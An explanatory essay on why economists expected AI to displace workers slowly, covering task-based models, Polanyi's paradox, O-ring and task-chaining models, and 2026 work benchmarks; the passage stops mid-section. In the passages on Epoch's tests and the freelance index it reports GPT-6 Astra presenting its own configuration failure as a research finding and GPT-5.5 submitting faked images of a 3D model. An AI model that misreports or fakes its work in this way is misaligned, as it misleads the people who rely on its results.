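# Why economists expected AI to replace workers slowly, and how that expectation has fared

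## Tasks, jobs and what slow replacement means

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, and technological unemployment is the joblessness that people fear will follow. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does cognitive work, such as recognising images or answering questions. From about 2013, a number of engineers, entrepreneurs and academics predicted that robots and AI would soon remove a large share of the jobs in rich countries. Many economists expected a slower and milder change. They mostly accepted that the machines were getting better, but doubted that people would lose their jobs soon after a machine could do their work, or that the loss of some jobs would lower total employment. The argument started again in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot far more capable than the systems of the 2010s.

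### A job is a bundle of tasks

The economists' case starts from the difference between tasks, jobs and occupations. A job consists of tasks, which are single activities such as reading a scan or answering a billing query. An occupation is a category in official statistics that groups many jobs, some of them very different from each other. A 2022 article published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives truck drivers as an example. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks used a figure of three million, which also covers sales workers who drive. About 1.7 million people drove heavy and tractor-trailer trucks, and some of them drove cement trucks, which rarely make long motorway trips.

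Machines take over tasks one at a time. In the standard economic model, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a firm assigns each task to either workers or machines, and it gives machines more tasks as AI improves or equipment gets cheaper.

Suppose an electricity company employs 100 people to answer calls and messages from customers. Each of them does ten tasks, including explaining a bill, taking a payment, changing an address, booking an engineer, hearing complaints and deciding whether to waive a late fee. A new AI system could do the first four. The job's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, is then 40 per cent, whether or not the company uses the system.

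Suppose the company buys the system and uses it only for payments and address changes. It has then automated two tasks out of ten. If those two tasks took up a quarter of everyone's hours, and customers call as often as before, 75 people can do the remaining work. Displacement is the loss of work for the other 25. Some of them may never be dismissed, because a firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Total employment covers the whole economy, so it depends on whether the 25 find other work, on what the company's owners and customers do with the money saved, and on hiring in firms outside the electricity business.

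*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that exposure measures cannot show whether any firm will buy the technology, which tasks it would hand over, or who would lose their jobs as a result. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the widely repeated finding that 80 per cent of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10 per cent of the tasks are exposed to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. This finding is compatible with almost any number of lost jobs, including none. At the electricity company, for example, address changes alone would make up 10 per cent of the tasks.

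A job can still disappear before AI takes over all its tasks. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), this happens when the tasks left to people are too few or too intermittent to justify keeping a dedicated worker. If AI took over eight of the ten tasks, the electricity company might pass the remaining complaints to its billing department and close the call centre.

Call centres have used recorded menus and speech recognition for many years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US employment of customer service representatives nonetheless rose by 23 per cent between 1999 and 2009 and by 32 per cent between 2008 and 2018, when it reached almost three million. Firms were moving many of these jobs abroad at the same time. The bureau then projected a 2 per cent fall between 2019 and 2029.

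### Three claims inside one expectation

"AI will replace workers slowly" combines three claims, and evidence can support one while weakening another. All three appear in Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), for which 1,896 technology builders, analysts and other invited experts answered a question about jobs in 2025.

One claim is that firms would adopt the machines slowly. Jari Arkko, an internet engineer at Ericsson, told Pew that some of the technologies would take a long time to deploy at any scale. Historical evidence supported this view. Edwin Mansfield, whose work informed the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), studied twelve innovations in four industries. He found that an average of about 14 years passed between invention and first commercial use, and that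 it then took 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow. Frank Lynn, in another study for the commission, looked at 20 innovations and found that the time between a technical discovery and the recognition of its commercial value fell from about 30 years before the First World War to 9 years after the Second. The commission acknowledged that these samples were small. The claim is fairly easy to test for AI, because surveys can show how many firms use it and for how much of their work.

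Another claim is that adoption would change jobs more often than end them. Michael Kende, an economist who responded to Pew, gave the example of a self-driving car that makes its owner more productive without putting a chauffeur out of work. But this claim can be true even when many people lose their jobs. At the electricity company, 75 people kept an altered job and 25 lost theirs, so more jobs changed than ended, yet the workforce shrank by a quarter. Testing the claim therefore requires knowing both what the remaining workers do and how many remain.

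The economists' remaining claim is that total employment would hold up even where some occupations shrank, and a great deal of history supported it. The labour economist David Autor noted in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that agriculture employed 41 per cent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, while the share of the population in work rose over the century. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show the same pattern over a shorter period. Between 1999 and 2018, US occupations that shrank by more than 5 per cent lost 8.5 million jobs, nearly a third of their jobs, to trade and offshoring as well as to machines, but the total number of US jobs rose by 19.5 million.

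The claims could all fail together. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US central bank, Barr (2026) described such a case as a "jobless boom", in which AI agents quickly displace professional and service workers and much of the population can no longer find work. The claims could also fail one at a time. Firms might adopt AI fast but keep their staff and give them different tasks. Or adoption might take decades and still eliminate an occupation, as the slow adoption of earlier technology nearly did with US telephone operators, whose numbers fell from about 51,000 to 5,000 between 1999 and 2018.

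### Frictions and demand

If all 100 people at the electricity company still have their jobs five years after the AI system came on the market, we cannot tell why from the headcount alone. The company may keep its billing records in an old database that the system cannot read, or a regulator may require a person to handle payments. Either would be a friction, which is anything that delays or limits the automation of a task after a machine becomes able to do it.

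Or perhaps the machine does take the payments, and because each call now costs less, the company has extended its opening hours, so customers who used to give up now get through. If the work left for people grows by a third, the company needs 100 workers again instead of 75. This demand effect, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls a scale effect, keeps people employed after automation has happened. A simpler possibility is that the AI system never worked as well as its makers said.

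| Why 100 people still have jobs | Who takes the payments | Calls answered | When the protection ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The machine cannot do the task | People | As before | When the technology improves |
| Friction | People | As before | When the obstacle goes |
| Demand effect | The machine | More than before | When customers stop wanting more |

A friction postpones displacement, which can then happen quickly once the friction is gone. A demand effect can last as long as people buy more of the product as it gets cheaper. For example, partial automation of warehouses may cut prices and expand online shopping enough to raise the number of warehouse workers, but if online sales level off while automation continues, sales growth will no longer offset the lost jobs.

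Automation's effect on demand for labour depends partly on how much better the machine is than the person it replaces. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review that the polling company Gallup wrote for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe three effects of automation. Displacement lowers demand for labour, while higher productivity raises it in the tasks that people keep, and the creation of new tasks also raises it. In their example of an automated call centre, customers get worse help than they would from a person, the firm saves a little money, and output hardly grows, so displacement outweighs the other effects. On this account, mediocre machines threaten workers more than excellent ones do, at least while there are still tasks that only people can do.

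Some economists expected small effects for reasons other than friction. Robert Gordon, whom the same review discusses, thought that digital technology was less important than the inventions of 1870 to 1970. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson thought that AI was powerful but needed large complementary investments, in new skills and reorganised firms, before it would show up in productivity figures. Both views imply several years of little effect in the productivity statistics, but only the second implies that a larger effect should follow.

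### How to score a forecast of job loss

Some forecasts estimate technical potential, meaning the share of jobs made up of work that machines could do, while others predict how many jobs will be gone by a given year. Employment data can refute only the second kind, because firms may leave technical potential unused for decades. Readers and journalists often confuse the two. The best-known number of the period, a 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, was an estimate of potential, yet the 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article compared it with actual declines as though it were a predicted fall in employment.

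A forecast also needs a horizon, because without a date it can never be proved wrong. The largest US job losses between 1999 and 2018 included data entry workers (down 66 per cent) and typists (down 80 per cent), whose work the personal computer had been eroding since the early 1980s. A forecaster who said in 1985 that typists would be gone within ten years would have been right about the direction but wrong about the date.

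The hardest part is working out what employment would have been otherwise. A growing population buys more and supplies more workers, so the number of jobs normally rises. Total US employment grew by 6.6 per cent from 2008 to 2018, so an occupation that stayed the same size made up a smaller share of all jobs by the end. Customer service employment grew almost five times as fast as the total over the same years, but it might have grown faster still without recorded phone menus. No one can observe what would have happened, so economists estimate it, usually by comparing occupations, firms or places that adopted a technology with similar ones that did not.

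Pew Research Center asked whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they had created by 2025. The question meets most of these conditions, since it names an outcome and a year. Of the respondents, 48 per cent expected net displacement and 52 per cent did not. Because the respondents chose to take part, the split shows only that informed people disagreed. The US evidence leans towards the 52 per cent. In February 2026 Barr reported that job creation had been near zero over the previous year, but the labour force had hardly grown either, and unemployment was close to its long-run level. This does not settle the question, because unemployment can stay low while AI destroys jobs if other parts of the economy are hiring.

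### Worry about automation before 2013, and the two camps

In the early nineteenth century English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines that threatened their trade, but the closest precedent for the present debate came with the first commercial computers. US unemployment stayed high after 1953, and in February 1961 *Time* magazine warned in "The Automation Jobless" that machines were starting to do office work and that new industries hired too few people to make up the difference. Ben Seligman, in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, argued that mature industries such as cars, steel and clothing could not expand their sales enough to replace the jobs they had cut. In other words, he predicted that the demand effect would fail. Congress responded in 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, for which Mansfield and Lynn supplied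 their studies. The commission reasoned that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter working hours. Output growth had slowed from 5.2 per cent a year in 1947–53 to 2.4 per cent in 1953–60, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth recovered to more than 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it still took displacement seriously and recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for the long-term unemployed. By the late 1960s unemployment was down to 3.5 per cent and the debate had faded.

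Worry about automation returned in the late 1980s, this time over pay, when economists noticed that computers seemed to benefit educated workers more than others. After 2010 the worry was about jobs again. Software began to recognise images and speech, prototype cars drove themselves, and Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee warned in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that there had never been a worse time to be a worker with only ordinary skills.

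By the middle of the decade, journalists commonly divided the debate into two camps. Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?* contrasted technologists, who thought robots would take the jobs, with economists, who pointed to two centuries in which automation had created more jobs. This division was roughly right, but there were exceptions on both sides. Brynjolfsson is an economist, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, told Pew that technology would continue to create more jobs than it destroyed.

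In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), a centre at the University of Chicago's business school, asked a panel of leading US economists whether they agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Of the 42 members whose answers appear in the Clark Center's *Robots*, 34 agreed and one disagreed. Nancy Stokey of Chicago commented that if automation had reduced employment over two centuries, "almost no one would be working anymore." The panel was much less optimistic about pay. Fifteen of the 42 agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, and nine disagreed.

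The employment question was about the past, however, and the technologists argued that the future would be different. Autor conceded that history could not settle this, and that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. He based his own forecast on the view that tasks requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense remained immensely hard to automate.

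## Tasks that machines could not do

Autor's view that machines could not show flexibility, judgement or common sense came from a theory more than ten years old. The theory started from the fact that a conventional computer program is a list of written instructions. If nobody can write down the steps of a task, a programmer cannot automate it, however cheap computers become.

### Rules and routine tasks

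In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not the task is dull. Bookkeeping and watching the temperature of a steel finishing line are routine because an engineer can specify in advance what to do in every case. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque are nonroutine, although most adults do both without much thought.

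Their model has two kinds of work, and a firm needs both:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is computing, N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other, unit for unit, in its routine tasks. It will pay a person no more for a unit of routine work than a computer would cost, so routine pay falls when computing gets cheaper. Firms then do far more routine processing, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive and better paid. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work. Workers who can do either kind move to nonroutine work.

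The formula protects workers only because computers (C) add to routine work (R) and never to nonroutine work (N). If machines could add to N as well, the same competition would tie nonroutine pay to the price of a machine. The three economists knew they were making an assumption about the technology of their day. They wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and noted in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was under development but had played little part so far.

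The assumption fitted the evidence from 1960 to 1998 well. "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" combines a government catalogue of what each occupation involves with census and survey data for those years. From the 1970s, Americans did less routine work and more nonroutine work that involves analysis or dealing with people. The shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, so an older trend is unlikely to explain it. The shift also appeared among workers at every level of education, so it did not simply reflect a growing number of graduates.

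### Polanyi's paradox

The theory did not explain why so much ordinary work was hard to reduce to rules. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, took his answer from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can break an egg on the rim of a bowl, identify a bird species from a glimpse, write a persuasive paragraph or form a hypothesis without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers cannot write code for a task if nobody can tell them its rules, a problem Autor called Polanyi's paradox.

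This protected two groups of workers. Managers and professionals do what Autor called abstract tasks, which involve solving problems, persuading people and using intuition. Cleaners, cooks and home health aides do manual tasks, in which every room or patient is a little different and the worker has to look, adapt and often talk. Workers in the middle, in clerical, sales and factory jobs with well-understood procedures, had the least protection. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of US employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. The share of employment in middle-wage occupations also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries that Autor looked at.

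A cleaner is harder to replace than someone who does calculations all day, which seems odd. Autor argued that people invented arithmetic and logic for formal problems, so the rules are already written down. Sight, balance and grip evolved, so to program them an engineer would have to work out what the body does unconsciously.

### Driving, and a way round the missing rules

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane used driving as one of their main examples of a task that would be hard to automate. They described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to take in the cars, lights, pedestrians and perhaps a policeman all at once. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that could reproduce the driver's behavior. Within about ten years, Google's prototype cars were driving on public roads.

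Autor did not think that the prototypes had refuted the argument. He observed that engineers can sometimes make a nonroutine task routine by changing its surroundings. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken ones in the street. In warehouses with equipment from Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor while people still picked up the goods. He put the Google car in the same class, comparing it to a train on invisible tracks. The car compared its sensor readings with maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and if it met an unexpected detour, or a policeman where the map had a traffic light, it handed control back to the person inside.

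Machine learning was the other way round the problem, and it has turned out to matter much more. Autor used the example of recognizing a chair. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but would soon find that some chairs have no arms or no back. If she relaxed the definition, it would include tables. With machine learning she instead collects many pictures, labels the ones that show chairs, and has the software work out statistically which features make the label likely. Nobody has to know the rule that defines a chair, because the method needs only plenty of examples, computing power and a way of telling right answers from wrong ones.

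In 2014 the results were mixed. IBM's Watson had beaten champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had also offered Toronto as the answer to a question about US cities. Autor reported that some computer scientists expected human-level performance once there was more data and computing power, while others thought that such systems would be right on average but wrong in the exceptional cases that matter most. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who produced the 47 per cent estimate of 2013, were optimistic about the technology and thought that only a few engineering bottlenecks stood in the way. In 2015 Autor wrote that machines would not soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks.

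The paradox explained why people could not write certain programs, so it limited automation only as long as programmers had to write out the rules. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, though driverless trucks have been slower to arrive.

### Writing, coding, analysis and conversation

Machines have overcome their earlier limits most in work done with words, numbers and code. In 2003 Autor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who complained that the language programs of the time could not handle idioms, metaphors and bad grammar. Chatbots have been able to handle all three since 2022.

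Current systems also operate ordinary office software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing data and testing websites among the model's uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work on a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On Autor's account, machines should be strong at formal reasoning of this kind.

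Good test scores do not show whether an employer could use a model's output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tried to test this on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

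The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Everything else would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65 per cent is therefore much less useful to an employer than it sounds, because someone still has to find and fix the faults until the output is good enough to use as it is. Models can also improve for a long time with little effect on staffing, then quite suddenly become good enough at a given task, as happened with the charts. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are a narrow base for general conclusions, but the people marking the work knew exactly what they needed. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and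 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found none that met the standard for employees. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6.2 Astra, promising "professional outputs that match industry standards" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Whole projects

Most paid work comes in larger pieces than a single task. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, on complete freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a paying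 client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gave more details in *AI打工大排行* (2026). US export controls interrupted the test, so Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the progress came from the way the testers set up the agents. A second agent now played a demanding client, which opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

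Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the share is probably higher now, but in that measurement the best agent failed at more than four projects in five. Length alone does not seem to explain the failures. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for the agents, whereas in programming they tend to be. Many of the projects depend on specialist software and on how the finished work looks or sounds, and agents are weaker in both areas.

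### Open-ended work that is hard to check

Epoch's test included a small research project in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Nothing in the code was broken, and a reader in a hurry could have believed the result. On the design task, Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to copy.

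In the freelance index, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones. 新智元 reported that the AI evaluators ranked the models in roughly the right order, but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people had given it, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

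This is probably another form of Polanyi's paradox. Learning from examples removed the need to write down how to do a task, but someone still has to recognise when it has been done well. That is easy with chairs, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. But an experienced person often knows that something is wrong with a research plan or a piece of graphic design before being able to say what. That makes it harder to train a system on such work, and harder for an employer to trust the system with it. Work that depends on this kind of judgement has remained better protected from automation than writing or calculation as such, although the rise from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight or nine months included projects of this sort.

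### Physical handling

Manual work remains the most protected from automation, probably because AI could learn from vast amounts of human writing and code on the internet but had nothing comparable for manual tasks. In 2014 no robot could match a warehouse picker at a reasonable cost.

Robots are now improving quickly, however. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, tracks five sets of test tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and to 43 per cent in the next three months. Performance on tasks that need precision had not measurably improved for a year before the recent jump. The two top-ranked systems are large language models, ahead of any software built specially to control robots, so progress in chatbots has begun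 to carry over to robots.

Cleaners and cooks are not at immediate risk, because a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time still fails one time in five. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that, if the pace since September continues, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, for about $12 each. The forecast rests on only three months of data, and an unfamiliar kitchen is less orderly than a test bench.

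### What has to explain slow replacement now

At the electricity company, current systems can explain bills, take payments, change addresses, book engineers and talk to angry customers. It is less certain that they can judge when to waive a fee, since a bad decision may look reasonable on paper. The engineer who goes out to repair a meter is unlikely to be replaced by a robot this year.

The oldest reason for expecting slow replacement still applies to much physical work and to projects where quality is hard to judge, but it no longer applies to a large part of office work. It is also now a poor basis for long forecasts. In 2003 an economist could list the safe tasks and expect the list to last for years, whereas the 2026 measurements have changed substantially within months.

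This makes the economists' expectation testable. If people kept their jobs in customer service, clerical work and programming mainly because machines could not do the work, employment in those occupations should start to fall soon after machines became able to do it. If employment holds up for years, frictions, rising demand or the tasks still left to people must be protecting it.

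## Bottleneck tasks inside a job

Most jobs still contain at least one task that current machines do badly, and economists disagree about how well that task protects workers from being replaced. If the tasks in a job were independent, a firm whose machines took over nine of ten equally time-consuming tasks would need only a tenth of its workers, assuming unchanged sales. Several economists argue that the tasks depend on each other, so doing one better raises the value of the others. In that case, workers who do the remaining task may become more valuable to the firm.

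### When every task has to go right

The idea comes from development economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the simplest version, output is the product of the quality of every task:

Q = q1 × q2 × ... × qn

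Here n is the number of tasks, and each q lies between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (perfect work).

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. If a person does every task at a quality of 0.9, output is 0.35. If a machine takes over nine of the tasks and does them at 0.99, output rises to 0.82. Raising the quality of the person's remaining task from 0.90 to 0.95 would then add 0.046 to output, about 2.4 times the 0.019 it would have added before the machine arrived. Even if the machine did its nine tasks perfectly, output would reach only 0.9, because the person's task would limit it.

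If output were the average of the ten qualities, the machine would raise it from 0.9 to 0.98, and an improvement in the last task would be worth the same as before. The argument in the worker's favor therefore depends on output being the product of the qualities.

In Kremer's model, firms match people who make few mistakes with each other, and pay rises steeply with skill. A reliable machine can play the same role as a skilled colleague. From this, Autor concluded in 2015 that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, it increases "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain." *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces the passage.

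### What workers do with the time they save

Kremer's formula leaves out time. A person who no longer has to do some of her tasks has hours to spare, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, built a model around what she does with them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through it step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time she gives it multiplied by her productivity, a. Because the qualities multiply, she does best to divide her day evenly. The firm can rent a machine for any task, at a rent r, and the machine does that task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, she spreads the same hours over the others, and output becomes:

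Q = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has four tasks and spends two hours of an eight-hour day on each. We set the quality of her work on each task at 1, so output is also 1. Suppose also that any machine that takes over a task does it at quality 1.

| Tasks the machines do | Her hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
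| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 |

Automating one of the worker's four tasks more than doubles output, even though the machine does that task no better than she did, because she spends forty more minutes on each of the other three. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Output would stay the same even if the machine were less than half as good as she was at the task.

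The same example shows why automation can happen in sudden jumps. Suppose a machine rents for 1.4 times the value of the worker's original output. One machine adds 1.37, so renting it alone loses money. Two machines add 3 and cost 2.8, so renting both is profitable. As the machines gradually improve, the firm goes from renting none at quality 0.97 to renting two at quality 0.98. From outside, a long period of technical progress would seem to have no effect, and then the job would change all at once.

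Pay can rise as well. With two machines of quality 1, the firm has 1.2 left after rent, compared with 1 before, and if the rent fell to 0.5 it would have 3. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation because machines raise the value of the tasks that people keep. How much the worker gets depends on how hard firms compete for her, and customers would have to buy enough extra output for the firm to still need as many people.

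The gains in the table are too large to take literally, because the model implies that doubling a worker's hours would multiply output by sixteen, which would not happen in any real job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models let workers move effort between tasks without limit, and develops one in which they cannot. The mechanism is most believable where extra attention clearly improves the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and takes more care over strategy. By contrast, an extra hour spent deciding whether to waive a £10 late fee at the electricity company would be wasted.

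### Chains of AI steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the order of tasks makes no difference. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the order matters a great deal with AI, because someone has to check its output. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which a person can either do by hand or give to an AI system and then check. The largest savings come from a chain, in which the AI does several steps in a row and the person checks only the last. A data scientist, for example, might let the AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report.

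If the AI gets a step wrong, the whole chain fails and has to run again. The expected human time is the time needed to check the last step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. As in Kremer's model, the probabilities of the steps multiply. A chain of ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, works 35 per cent of the time, so the person checks nearly three attempts on average. If each step has a 99 per cent chance, the average falls to 1.1.

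Demirer and colleagues use a four-step workflow to show why the order of steps matters. Two steps are fairly easy for AI. Each takes, say, 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check an AI attempt, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The other two are hard for AI. Each takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes to check an attempt, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Using AI for a single easy step takes 8.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm therefore uses no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check. They then take 12.2 minutes on average instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24.

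Automating one easy step therefore brings no gain until the step next to it can be automated too. In this example, AI becomes worth using on the easy steps once its success rate reaches about 61 per cent if they are side by side, or 75 per cent if they are apart. Better models change nothing until they reach the threshold, when the firm hands both steps to AI together. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why new technology often raises productivity only after a delay.

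AI can also take over a task that people do better, as part of a chain, if stopping for a person takes longer than letting the AI try again. In another example from the same work, the AI fails 70 per cent of the time on the middle step of three, and a person does that step in less time. Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 units of time in total. Giving all three steps to the AI, and repeating them until the result is right, takes 15.6.

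This result assumes that the person at the end notices every failure, but that person may miss some. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, for example, was faulty but could have convinced a hurried reader. Where early errors are hard to see at the end, a careful firm will keep people in the middle of the workflow, so its chains will be short.

*Workflows and Automation* gives a different reason for a slow start. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones. A lawyer who has read the documents herself, for example, argues the case better. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, so automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little output. Automating the rest adds more, because workers no longer have a reason to keep doing some of the tasks themselves.

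### What an average of exposure leaves out

A standard exposure estimate rates each task in a job and uses the average rating to measure how much the job will change. Imas objects that this assumes the tasks are separable. Gans and Goldfarb say such an index will overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on each other. In the four-step workflow, both arrangements would get the same average score, though the firm hands half the steps to AI in one and none in the other.

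An average also doesn't show which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that when a machine takes over the simpler part of an occupation, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and they earn more. When it takes over the expert part, more people qualify, so employment can grow while pay lags. Their lecture *Expertise* (2026) gives two examples from the United States between 1980 and 2018. Spelling checkers took over the easy part of proofreading, and employment of proofreaders fell by 60 per cent while their hourly pay rose by 44 per cent, more than twice the rise in other occupations. Navigation software made it unnecessary for taxi drivers and chauffeurs to know the streets, and their employment rose by 249 per cent while their pay rose by 16 per cent, a little less than in other occupations. Ride-hailing companies also opened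 up a market that licensing had restricted, so expertise is probably only part of the explanation for taxis.

Newer evidence only partly fits this account. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. In that study, only automation that lowered the expertise a job requires predicted stagnant wages and job losses. Autor and Thompson would expect the stagnant wages, but they would expect employment in those occupations to grow.

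Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to build bottlenecks into an index of AI exposure for 923 US occupations. They used a bottleneck rule to combine the scores for each activity, and marked down activities in which a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or an injury. Data scientists still scored as highly exposed, at about 0.70. However, the scores came from four fairly small language models, and the index does not show whether firms have automated more in high-scoring occupations.

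### When the last human task goes

In the O-ring model, a worker is valuable because there is still something only she can do. In the four-task example, once machines do the other three tasks, she spends all day on the last one and reaches a quality of 4. Replacing her with a machine of quality 1 would cut output from 4 to 1, so a machine has to be four times as good as she was when she divided her day among all four tasks. This makes the last task harder to automate, but automating it also saves her entire wage, which automating any earlier task did not do.

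Imas illustrates the second force with a firm that invests $10 million to automate one task. The firm keeps paying the worker if the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, but it can eliminate the position if this is the only task left. Firms therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores.

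A reader who commented on Imas's essay concluded that workers in jobs with many connected tasks would become more and more valuable, then abruptly lose their jobs once AI took over the last task. Workers in jobs with separable tasks would see a steadier, more predictable decline. If this is right, rising pay in a partly automated occupation is weak evidence that the occupation is safe.

How abrupt the change is depends on how long focus keeps improving the work. If a fee decision gets no better after the first ten minutes, the machine needs only to match ordinary human work, and the last task is automated sooner. Pay may also fall before then. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker contributes more but the firm could also manage better without her.

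### Jobs that a firm can split

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." He was describing the focus mechanism, and assuming that every worker keeps a share of the remaining 10 per cent.

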